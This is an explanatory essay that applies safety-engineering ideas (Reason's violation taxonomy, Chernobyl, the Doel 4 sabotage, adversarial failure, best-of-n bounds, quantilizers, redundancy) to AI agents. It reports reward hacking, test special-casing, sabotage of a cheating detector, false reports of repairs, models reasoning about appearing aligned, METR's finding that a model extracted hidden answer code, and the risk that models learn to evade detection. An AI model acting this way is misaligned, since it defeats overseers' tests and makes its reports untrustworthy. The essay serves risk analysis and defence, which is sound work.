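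Control rods absorb neutrons and normally reduce the power. At Chernobyl, however, each rod had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When a fully withdrawn rod started to descend, the graphite displaced the water beneath it and briefly increased the reaction at the bottom of the core. The shutdown system could therefore increase the power instead of reducing it. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisory group, calls this effect probably decisive, though nobody knows for certain what started the final surge.

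Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna in 1986 that the Chernobyl accident was caused by an improbable combination of rule violations by the operators. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group accepted this at first, but re-examined the alleged violations six years later.

| Alleged violation | What the IAEA group concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
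| Running all eight main pumps | No document forbade it, but the flow in some pumps was too high |
| Leaving too small a margin of control rods in the core | A real violation, and important for reasons that the operators did not know |
| Switching off the emergency core cooling | The chief engineer had approved it for the test |
| Disabling the shutdown signal for low water in the steam drums | The operators did not do this, and the rules would have allowed it |
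| Disabling the shutdown signal for loss of both turbines | Normal procedures required it at low power |

Reason classifies the Chernobyl operators' actions in the last half hour before the explosion as mistaken circumvention, or "misvention", a violation that rests on a mistake. He writes that they shut down one safety system after another in apparent ignorance of the reactor's physics. The IAEA found that some of those shutdowns broke no rule, which makes the ignorance more important and the violations less so.

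The rod margin shows how the two mix. The regulations told operators to shut the reactor down if the margin fell below the equivalent of 15 rods. According to Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl and similar plants thought this limit was for controlling how power was distributed in the core. The reactor's documentation did not mention that the emergency system could increase power instead of reducing it. Engineers had discovered this effect in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant in Lithuania, and the chief designer promised changes that he did not make. The margin was also hard to read, because the equipment for calculating it stood about 50 metres from the control console and needed 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation, according to the IAEA group.

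On Reason's tree, the operators intended their actions but not the explosion, so they were not saboteurs. They broke the rule on the rod margin, but the procedures were not both intelligible and correct, which makes this a system-induced violation. Changing the test on the spot is harder to excuse. The IAEA group calls those unapproved changes the most reprehensible part of the operators' conduct, because the staff knew the plant was in a very different condition from the one intended.

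Soviet psychologists compared the Chernobyl staff with those at other nuclear plants and found them no better or worse. In 1991 a Soviet commission added that a whole shift had acted together, not one reckless individual. These findings don't prove that another crew would have done the same that night, but they make it less plausible that replacing the operators would have solved the problem.

The taxonomy has a weakness even when no AI is involved, because an investigator can only identify a violation by relying on someone's account of the rules. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, that account came from Soviet officials, who left out the defect in the Soviet-designed control rods. Calling the operators' acts violations drew attention to the operators, and it took years for some of that attention to shift back to the designers.

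### Doel 4

On 5 August 2014 the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium shut down automatically after someone opened a valve by hand and drained the lubricating oil from its steam turbine. The valve was a safety device for moving the oil quickly to an emergency reservoir in a fire. There was no fire, and The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that nobody had ordered the valve opened. About 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes, and VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* put the estimated repair bill at 30 million euros. The turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant. World Nuclear News' *'Significant damage' to Doel 4 turbine* reports that Belgium's nuclear regulator said the incident had not affected the safety of workers or the public and was probably caused by "voluntary manual intervention".

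The regulator's phrase covers the first half of the tree's opening question, whether someone intended the action. Nobody could answer the second half with certainty. VRT NWS reported that investigators were concentrating on terrorism and that one official, André Vandoren, believed someone had spent a long time preparing the crime. But an employee with a grudge could have opened the same valve, as could someone who wanted to stop the turbine without knowing how expensive the damage would be. The investigation ended after seven years without a conclusion.

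The remedies for error would have done little to prevent the sabotage at Doel 4. A clearer label on the valve would have helped the person who opened it, and more training might have enabled them to do more damage. NOPSEMA recommends discipline for sabotage, but that requires identifying the culprit. In *Doel 4*, Electrabel, the plant's operator, expresses regret that prosecutors never did.

The reactor restarted on 19 December 2014 after 600 people had worked on the turbine. Electrabel took additional measures, including cameras, and the regulator imposed stricter safety and security rules on every Belgian nuclear plant, according to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*. They could do this without knowing who had opened the valve or why, just as organizations run insider programmes without suspecting anyone in particular.

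### Three coding agents

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to write a program that calculates parking charges. The company supplies three tests, which check that ten minutes is free, two hours costs £4 and a full day costs £20. Consider three agents that go wrong.

The first agent charges for every hour a driver begins, but the company wanted it to charge only for completed hours. This is a mistake in Reason's sense, and a fairly innocent one. If the agent had planned the right formula and then written £40 instead of £4, the error would look more like a slip. The analogy is looser than it seems, because the plan a language model writes down may not be what produced its code. But engineers can fix either fault with clearer instructions and more tests, whatever process inside the model caused it.

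Another agent writes a program that recognizes the three test cases, returns the expected answers and charges nothing for any other stay. Whether this practice, which programmers call special-casing the tests, is a violation depends on the instructions. The agent broke a rule if the company asked for a program that works for any length of stay. If the company only said "make the tests pass", the agent did what it was told, and the nearest human case in Reason's scheme is the British train crews who wrecked the timetable by insisting on every rest break in the rule book. But the crews wanted to cause disruption, and nothing about the parking program suggests that the agent did.

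Special-casing could also be a situational violation. If one of the tests contains an error and expects £5 for two hours, no program that follows the tariff can pass all three. The agent is then in the same position as the shunter with the short coupling, and the company should correct the test before it questions the agent's character. Reason uses "optimizing" violation to describe thrill-seeking, so the term doesn't fit special-casing, even though the agent is optimizing its score.

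The last agent has to repair a tool that detects special-casing in other programs. It removes the part that works and reports the repair as complete. If a human programmer did this deliberately, we would call it sabotage. But the agent may have blundered, since it could have deleted a line that it wrongly took to be redundant and then described its work too confidently. We often can't tell which happened from a single log. If the agent repeatedly removes the working part over a hundred runs, while leaving equally obscure code alone, a blunder is much less likely.

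### From cheating on tests to sabotage

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of how the second kind of behaviour can lead to the third. The researchers first trained a language model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by trial and error on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training process, choosing tasks where they knew such cheating would earn a reward. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

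They then asked the model to help write code for detecting cheating. Nobody had trained it to do damage, but it tried to weaken the code in 12% of the runs. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear better behaved than it was. Ordinary training on conversations improved its behaviour in similar conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained in programming tasks.

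The researchers also found a simple remedy, which was to tell the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated almost every time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. Anthropic's explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to associate cheating with being a bad sort of system, and that permission breaks this association.

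The researchers set up artificial conditions, supplying the descriptions of cheating and selecting tasks where it would be rewarded, so the 12% does not estimate how often AI agents sabotage code in ordinary use. The result still counts against treating special-casing as a minor shortcut. Reason warned that a violation can make a later error more likely even if it does no harm itself, as speeding does. But Anthropic's model went from a violation to something resembling sabotage, which we would not expect from his account of everyday rule-breaking.

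### Do intention, rules and blame apply?

Reason's culpability tree uses what someone intended and which rules they knew to help decide whether to blame them. For an AI system, intent, knowledge of the rules and blame have to be judged separately.

Intention may be less of an obstacle than it first appears. Investigators at Doel could not rerun the day with a different reward for opening the valve, but developers can do roughly this with an agent. They can remove the advantage of special-casing and see whether the agent stops doing it, or give the agent a harmless way to get the same score. If its behaviour follows the score through many such changes, they have learned what drives it without deciding whether it has a mind. Damage that continues when the agent gains nothing from it in the task at hand is a harder case, because there is no obvious incentive to remove.

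Anthropic's added line suggests that something like knowing the rule matters. The cheating and the reward for it were much the same with and without the line, but the model behaved very differently afterwards. So whether an act counts as rule-breaking can affect a language model, though it would not affect a corroding valve. Developers should therefore record what they told a model as well as what it did, although this result doesn't show that the model understands rules as an employee does.

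Blame is the part of Reason's taxonomy that fits AI agents worst. The tree exists partly so that honest staff will report their errors without fear for their jobs, and an AI agent has no job to lose. A developer may penalize an action in training to change the system, but this doesn't imply that the system deserves the penalty. Blame makes more sense for the people involved. An investigator could apply the tree to the manager who approved the tests, and ask whether another competent manager would have noticed that three examples were too few.

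The substitution test is a thought experiment with people, but engineers can run it on AI models by giving the same task to another model. The other model should not be a copy of the first, since copies share the same faults. If models from several developers all special-case a task's tests, the tests are probably bad, just as a signal that many drivers miss is probably in the wrong place. A nurse is blameless if any competent nurse would have made the same error, but a company should not be reassured to learn that any available model would have weakened the detection tool, because its problem is then bigger than it thought.

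Most of the remedies don't depend on blame. Better design limits an agent's slips, and clearer instructions or further training can correct its mistakes. For violations, Reason's advice to make compliance the easiest way to work applies quite directly. The company can test the parking program on thousands of randomly chosen stays, so that writing the correct formula becomes easier than storing all the answers. Anthropic's permission line resembles one cure for situational violations, which is to stop forbidding what people are going to do anyway. This cure is incomplete because the program still doesn't work.

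Detection and punishment are more doubtful. They seem to have had limited effect on the North Sea operators, and with an agent they might also train it to avoid being caught. Discipline for sabotage has no clear equivalent for an agent. Developers can retrain it, but only against the damage they have found. Meanwhile, they can restrict what it can change, as the Belgians did with their power plants.

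### Describing behaviour only

A defender of Reason's taxonomy could drop the psychology and keep the categories as descriptions of what a system does. "Violation" would mean a departure from a written instruction, and "sabotage" would mean damage combined with either an action that defeats a safeguard or a report that conceals the damage. Engineers who disagree about whether a model has intentions could still agree that it deleted a test and reported that the test had passed. They could count such cases and compare successive versions of the model.

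Reason gives this approach some support. He says that different classifications serve different purposes, and that he favoured one based on intention partly because he was a psychologist studying mental processes. Airlines already do much of their monitoring without considering intention. Computers scan flight recordings and list hard landings and approaches that are too fast or too slow, without anyone needing to interview the pilot first.

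It is hard to infer causes from behaviour alone. Reason gives the example of a missed step. Someone may never have planned the step, may have forgotten it, may have left it out while working, or may have failed to notice during a later check that it was missing. The record would look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Anthropic's experiment has a similar difficulty, since a log of the cheating would have looked much the same whether or not the models had permission to cheat.

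The behavioural labels help in deciding what to do first, but they are a poor guide to what will fix the problem. A company that finds a disabled detection tool and a false report of its repair should restrict the agent's access straight away, even if the cause later turns out to be a blunder. It should not wait to establish a motive, because that can take years. At Doel, the motive was still unknown seven years later. Once access is restricted, the company can vary the instructions and the scoring to find the cause.

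## Failures that occur by chance and failures found by search

Accident-based practice assumes that faults do not seek out weak defences. Engineers who protect computers against criminals cannot assume this. *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), by the computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, compares a network under an opponent's control to a computer that belongs to Satan and gives subtly wrong answers at the most inconvenient moment. Most engineers work on Murphy's computer, named after the saying that whatever can go wrong will go wrong. Bruce Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001) explains that Murphy's computer has random errors, while Satan's contains an intelligent adversary who keeps trying to make things fail in the worst possible way.

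One of Britain's largest banks learned from its cash machines how failures found by search differ from failures that occur by chance. To let customers withdraw money at night, when its main computers were busy, the bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, but it didn't link the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-writing machine put someone else's account number on his own card, typed in his own PIN and took the other person's money. He taught the trick to others, and the bank eventually had to keep its machines online all the time.

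A worn strip would almost never cause this loss, because the damage would have to turn one valid account number into another and leave the PIN intact. The bank could have counted misread cards for years without learning anything about the criminal.

In 1978 Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that let two computers confirm each other's identity with three short messages. Seventeen years later Gavin Lowe noticed that an intruder could sit between two users and pass on their messages, so that one of them mistook him for the other. Anderson and Needham compare this to beating a grandmaster at postal chess by playing two grandmasters at once and sending each one's moves to the other. For 12 years, another well-known protocol had a flaw that let anyone who received a message pose as its sender. Seventeen years without a certain failure would be an impressive record for a pump, but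 it meant much less for Needham and Schroeder's protocol, because the danger depended on whether anybody had found the flaw.

Anderson and Needham report that in surveys of banking systems and utility meters, the great majority of security failures came from people exploiting ordinary blunders. The makers of one prepaid electricity meter protected the amount of money on each token but not the price per unit. Customers could get tokens with a unit price of a fraction of a cent, which kept the meter running almost forever. This is partly good news for conventional safety engineers, because ordinary care would have prevented many of these losses, but it also means that a system doesn't have to be brilliant to find a gap.

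### Ten checks, one of them weak

Suppose an insurer accepts claims from clinics on ten kinds of form, and a separate program checks each kind. Nine of the programs miss 0.1% of the claims they should refuse, and the tenth misses 5%. A bad claim has to get past only one of these programs, unlike in the Swiss cheese model, where the safeguards stand one behind another.

If the bad claims are honest mistakes by clerks, spread evenly over the forms, the insurer wrongly pays

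(9 × 0.1% + 5%) / 10 = 0.59%

of them. Now suppose a clinic gives the work to an AI agent that its developers trained to get as much money as possible out of each bill. If the agent learns which form has the weak check, it will put doubtful claims on that form, and the insurer will pay 5% of them. That is more than eight times the average, although none of the checks has become worse.

| | Honest mistakes, spread evenly | Agent that picks the weakest check |
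|---|---|---|
| Checks as they are | 0.59% | 5% |
| Nine good checks made perfect | 0.50% | 5% |
| Weak check improved to 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Perfecting the nine good checks would be a considerable achievement, and it would make no difference to the agent.

More generally, let fᵢ be the chance that check i misses a bad claim, and dᵢ the share of bad claims that reach it. The insurer wrongly pays a fraction

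d₁f₁ + d₂f₂ + … + d₁₀f₁₀

of all bad claims. When clerks make honest mistakes, the shares dᵢ have nothing to do with the failure rates fᵢ. When an agent searches for payment, dᵢ rises wherever fᵢ is high. The insurer's past statistics combine the quality of the checks with the habits of the clerks, so they stop being a guide when the clerks leave.

Ordinary safety practice would find the weak check if clerks often used the weak form. In that case, the check accounts for about 85% of the wrong payments (5 / 5.9), so anyone who investigated them would fix it first. But suppose that only one bad claim in 10,000 arrives on the weak form. Out of a million bad claims, about 1,000 then get past the nine good checks and only 5 get past the weak one. An engineer who wanted to reduce errors would sensibly work on the nine good checks, and the agent could still use the rare form for every claim.

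The agent reaches the 5% rate only if it knows which form has the weak check. If it has no idea, its claims are spread across the forms like the clerks', and the average of 0.59% applies again. If it picks the weak form half the time and one of the other nine otherwise, the insurer wrongly pays 2.55% of its claims. Even if the insurer tries to keep the weakness secret, the agent learns a little from every claim the insurer pays or refuses. Resubmitting can raise the agent's chance of success above 5%. With 20 independent attempts on the weak form, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

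### A rare exploit and many tries

Search also changes how rare an event must be before people can ignore it. Suppose that one draft claim in 10,000 happens to combine treatment codes in a way that makes the insurer pay twice. A reviewer who reads 1,000 drafts has only about a 10% chance of seeing one. But if the agent writes 10,000 drafts in training, the chance that at least one of them contains the exploit is

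1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If a clerk had stumbled on this combination, the insurer would have overpaid once and the clerk would probably never have known. But the agent's training rewards the draft for earning the most money and makes similar drafts more likely. If each further round of training doubled the odds of the exploit (an invented rate), it would appear in about 9% of drafts after ten rounds and 62% after fourteen. Qi and colleagues similarly point out that a route to failure that chance would trigger once in a million times may work every time for a human attacker who controls it.

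Training keeps the exploit only if it scores better than honest claims. If the insurer usually discovers double payments and demands the money back, and the developers include these losses in the score, training will make the exploit rarer.

### When accident statistics still limit the risk

Statistics from ordinary operation can still be useful for assessing an optimizing system. If engineers know how often an event occurs without selection, and how strongly the system selects, they can sometimes calculate an upper limit on the risk.

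The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers, a program scores them and the developers use the one with the highest score. A bad answer can win only if the model wrote it at least once. If the chance of a bad answer in one draw is p, the chance of getting at least one in n draws is no more than n times p, so

P(bad answer wins) ≤ n × p.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact formula for the probability that a particular answer wins among n draws. Let a be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than that answer, and b the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, the answer wins with probability aⁿ − bⁿ. Because a and b are at most 1, this is at most n(a − b), which is n times the answer's original probability.

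Suppose the clinic's agent writes 16 drafts of each claim and submits the one with the highest expected payment. If one in 10,000 drafts contains double billing, at most 0.16% of submitted claims will contain it. With 1,000 drafts per claim, the maximum is 10%, and the actual figure is 9.5% if the agent always submits a double-billed draft when there is one. With 10,000 drafts, the maximum is 100%, which doesn't help the insurer because no probability can be higher.

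Researchers also often measure the effect of selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a kind of average distance between the old and new probabilities. For best-of-n sampling, Beirami and colleagues prove that this distance is at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n. Earlier papers had wrongly treated this bound as the exact value. Between n = 10 and n = 1,000, the bound rises only about fourfold, while the ceiling on a rare event's probability rises a hundredfold. A developer who looks only at the average distance could easily conclude that the model has hardly changed, even though a rare fault has become fairly common.

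The ceiling of n × p holds only for independent draws from a fixed model. An agent that changes its next draft in response to the insurer's reply is not drawing independently, and retraining means the model is no longer fixed. Suppose the developers repeatedly pick the best of ten drafts and retrain the agent to write drafts like the winners. If the retrained agent reproduces the winners' probabilities exactly, each round multiplies the ceiling by ten, and four rounds are equivalent to one choice among 10,000 drafts. The exploit then has the same 63% chance as before, although the developers never compared more than ten drafts at a time.

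Engineers also need far more data when the agent selects among drafts. If reviewers find no double billing in N independent drafts, they can be 95% confident that its rate is below roughly 3/N. To show that fewer than 1% of submitted claims are double bills, 300 clean drafts are enough if the agent submits the first draft it writes. If it submits the best of 1,000, the rate among drafts has to be below one in 100,000, and engineers need about 300,000 clean drafts to show that.

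### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent whose design limits how hard it optimizes. She calls it a quantilizer and presented it at a workshop in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem with an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it accidentally causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the trades a careful human might make, with their usual frequencies. It ranks these trades by expected profit and chooses at random from the top fraction q, rather than taking the most profitable action it can find.

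With q = 1%, each trade in the top hundredth becomes 100 times as likely as before, and the agent never makes the others. In general, as *When to use quantilization* explains, no action gets more than 1/q times its base probability. If c is the harm that an action does to other people, and c is never negative, it follows that

expected c under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected c under the base distribution.

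Suppose that one in a million of the careful human's trades would set off a crash costing other people £1 billion, and that the rest are harmless. The human's expected harm is £1,000 per trade. For a quantilizer with q = 1%, the expected harm is at most £100,000 per trade. If the trade that causes the crash is also the most profitable, an agent that maximizes profit will always choose it and do £1 billion of harm each time.

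The guarantee depends on the base, and a ceiling of £100,000 per trade may well be unacceptable. A larger q lowers both the ceiling and the profit, and at q = 1 the agent just imitates the human. Taylor proved that if there is a limit on how many times more likely any action may become, no other rule achieves a higher expected score than her agent within that limit.

The ceiling requires that harm is never negative, because otherwise benefits could cancel out large harms in the base distribution and make the average small. If a trader unintentionally does £1 million of good to others half the time and £1 million of harm the other half, the average harm is zero, and so is the ceiling of 1/q times the average. But the quantilizer might choose only from the harmful half and do £1 million of harm.

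Quantilizing is also harder to make safe over long tasks. If an agent quantilizes each of three steps separately with q = 10%, a harmful sequence can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, and an AI agent may take hundreds of steps. The agent could instead quantilize over whole plans, which keeps the factor at ten, but developers would then need a safe base distribution of plans.

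Developers of language models more often penalize a model for moving away from the original model. Beirami and colleagues give the ideal result of such training, in which each answer's original probability is scaled in proportion to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, a single answer can become up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. That limit is too high to prevent a fault with a base rate of one in 10,000 from becoming common.

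### Whether to assign probabilities to an opponent

These ceilings all start from a measured frequency. People who defend airports or power grids against deliberate attack rarely have one, and risk analysts disagree about what to do instead. The standard method in nuclear power is probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the ways an accident could happen, estimate the probability and damage of each, multiply the two, and add up the results.

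Boaz Golany and his colleagues put the main objection in the title of their 2009 paper, *Nature Plays with Dice – Terrorists Do Not*. They compared how a defender should divide a budget among several sites against chance and against an opponent who will pick the worst site. In the first case, the money should go wherever it reduces the expected damage most, while in the second the defender should deal with the worst sites first.

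For the insurer with the rarely used form, these rules lead to opposite priorities. Halving the error rate of the nine good checks would prevent about 500 of the 1,005 wrong payments that honest mistakes cause, while repairing the weak check would prevent about five. But the first measure would leave the agent's success rate at 5%, and the second would reduce it to 0.1%.

Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox objected more broadly in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). Attackers can study their options before they choose, so they may act on information the defender lacks. The defender's experts might judge probabilities very well, given what they know, and still protect the wrong places. In the insurer's case, an expert who has seen a million claims from clerks would be right to say that the weak form hardly matters, until the agent discovers it.

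Braband (2017) makes a similar case from inside safety engineering in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*. He works on railway systems at Siemens, where engineers routinely calculate failure probabilities. He thinks this is a mistake for computer attacks, because targeted attacks don't occur at random and the discovery of one new vulnerability can suddenly make past data useless. He doesn't think subjective estimates solve the problem either, because a safety authority has to approve the result and lives depend on it.

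Braband is especially critical of a draft industrial standard that failed its vote. The draft told analysts to rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiply the ratings, and divide by 4 to find out how much protection they needed. The ratings are only ranks, so analysts know that "likely" is more than "possible" but not how much more. Braband asks what B × C / 4 would mean if the draft had used letters instead of numbers.

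Braband prefers to choose protection according to what the attacker can do. The lowest of four levels covers casual or unintended violations, and the highest covers a highly motivated attacker with extensive resources and specialist skills. The lowest level has 41 requirements. Braband found that railway safety standards directly cover more than half of them, and railway safety systems usually meet about another quarter as a matter of good practice. The "design basis threat" in nuclear security, a description of the attackers a plant must withstand, is a related idea.

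In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell and his colleagues defended the use of probabilities after the US National Academies had criticized the government's method of assessing bioterrorism risk. They didn't think any single method would be enough, but they wanted to keep probabilistic analysis as one of the methods used.

A good practical argument for their position is that a government cannot protect every site against the worst attack anyone can imagine. It has to decide which attacks to spend money defending against, and that decision implies a view of which attacks are likely. Braband's levels don't entirely avoid this judgement, because somebody still has to decide whether a signal box needs protection against a bored teenager or a foreign intelligence service. If people are going to make such judgements anyway, it seems better to write them down as probabilities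 that others can criticize.

### Working out the opponent's choice

Adversarial risk analysis is a compromise between these positions. It keeps the probabilities but derives them from what the opponent would want to do. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, apply it to employees who attack their own organization. In outline, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. She lists the defences she could adopt and the attacks the insider could make.
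2. She describes what the insider probably wants and believes, using ranges instead of exact values because she isn't sure.
3. A computer picks one possible insider from these ranges and calculates which attack would suit that insider best. It does this thousands of times.
4. The share of these trials in which an attack comes out best becomes the probability of that attack.
5. She chooses the defence with the best expected result, given those probabilities.

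An insider usually knows which defences are in place, so the defender has to repeat the calculation for each defence she is considering. She doesn't have to assume that each side knows the other's goals and beliefs, an assumption common in game theory that Joshi and colleagues regard as unrealistic.

Suppose the insurer runs 1,000 such trials with its ten original checks. In 700 of them the agent has worked out which check is weak and uses it, and in the other 300 it picks one of the good ones. The insurer should expect to pay 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 0.1% = 3.53% of bad claims. This lies between the 0.59% for honest mistakes and the 5% for an agent that always knows which check is weak. The figure of 700 comes from the insurer's assumptions about the agent, so the accuracy of the result depends on those assumptions.

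More seriously, the method can assign probabilities only to attacks on the list. The designers of OpenAI's boat race would not have listed circling in a lagoon, and simulating more opponents would not have added it. Brown and Cox's objection still applies here, because the opponent may know of an option the defender has never considered.

Developers who run trials on the agent itself can count what it does, including things they hadn't thought of. They can reasonably assign probabilities to behaviour that turns up in these trials, provided they also account for later selection. For gaps that nobody has found yet, it makes more sense to limit the damage an agent could do if it found one.

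### Cheating in tests of AI models

Some of the clearest evidence that AI systems find such gaps comes from tests of their abilities. In 2025 METR, a research organization that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often cheated on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. *Reproducing METR’s RE-bench reward hacking results*, a one-week student project, found the same behavior on one of these tasks, where an AI judge detected reward hacking in all ten runs. Ten runs is a small sample, but if the true rate were 70%, all ten would show reward hacking less than 3% of the time.

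Clearer instructions did not help, but an instruction that told the model more about its situation reduced the cheating to three runs in ten. This is encouraging, but it makes a ceiling harder to calculate, because the base rate p depends on how the task is worded. An engineer who measured p with the better instruction would underestimate the cheating under the original one.

Models also differ a good deal in their tendency to exploit gaps. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models in scenarios adapted from earlier experiments. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often even when the instructions told it not to, and the older o1-preview came second. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.5 cheated less than Claude 3.7. Claude 3.5 was also the judge, which is not ideal. This tendency should therefore be measured in each system rather than assumed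 to be the same in all of them.

In June 2026, cheating became extensive enough to spoil METR's (2026) estimate of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

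The estimate depends enormously on what METR does with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest estimate is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The 270-hour figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

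Excluding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. Those tasks may have had more bugs to exploit, or their honest solutions may have been harder to find. If the cheating had been like random noise, excluding the affected runs would have lost only some precision. Because it was concentrated in particular tasks, averaging over more runs of the same tests would not fix the problem.

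The 11.3-hour figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some tasks properly if it hadn't cheated. It may also be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success. METR relied partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

The result is strong evidence against the assumption that faults do not seek out weak defences, at least for this model in this kind of test. It is much weaker evidence about harm, because cheating on a programming task doesn't injure anyone, and METR thinks its prompts and the wording of the tasks may affect how often models cheat. An insurer couldn't use Sol's cheating rate as the chance of fraudulent claims, but it would be unwise to keep using the error rate of its clerks.

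METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was open. Because OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents, METR expected OpenAI to notice more dangerous tendencies too. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication, which METR says did not change its conclusions, but METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.) METR says it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection. A fall in detected cheating would be stronger evidence that models cheat less if a second detector, which misses different kinds of cheating, also found less of it.

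## Redundancy and the independence of safety layers

A second cheating detector adds redundancy, which in engineering means having more than one part that can do the same job. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was working out how to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority result.

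Suppose a chemical plant has three safeguards against overfilling a tank, and each fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or once in a million. The plant would need millions of trials to observe such a low rate directly, but a few thousand trials of each safeguard are enough to estimate the 1%. Downer argues that regulators depend on this shortcut. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants every safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours. That is about 114,000 years, far longer than any laboratory test.

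### Common causes

In June 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and all four of its engines stopped. The industry had thought the failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the aircraft glided below the cloud, and the crew landed safely in Jakarta.

In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail at once because they share a weakness. That weakness can be the people who maintain them. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff left the sealing rings out of the oil lines on all three engines. The weakness can also be a shared design. In 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 produced a number too big for it to handle and shut down. Its identical backup failed the same way within a fraction of a second, and the rocket broke up.

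The simplest way to put common causes into the calculation is the beta-factor model. Let p be the chance that a safeguard fails, and β the share of its failures that come from a cause which disables all the safeguards. With n safeguards,

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

For the tank, with p = 1%, β = 10% and n = 3, the first term is 0.001 and the second is less than a millionth. So all three safeguards fail together about one time in a thousand, which is a thousand times as often as expected.

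| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Three safeguards | Five safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Adding two more safeguards to the plant's three would reduce the risk very little unless β, the fraction of a safeguard's failures that come from a cause shared with the others, is close to zero. The plant would do better to find out what its three safeguards have in common, such as a power supply or a technician.

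### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Physical parts often wear out at different times, but software doesn't wear out, and a copied program contains the same mistakes as the original. In the 1970s, computer scientists therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority result.

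Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the project with each other, and each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million further tests and compared their results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

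Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the tests, more than one program failed. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, handled an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. The programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes as the others.

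On average, one program failed on about 702 tests in a million, and two programs failed together on about 13. Adding a second program therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 54, a large improvement, but the factor would have been about 1,900 if the programs had failed independently. Pairs also differed widely. One program from Irvine failed only 97 times, but a program from Virginia failed on 94 of the same tests. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never on the same test as any of the nine Virginia programs.

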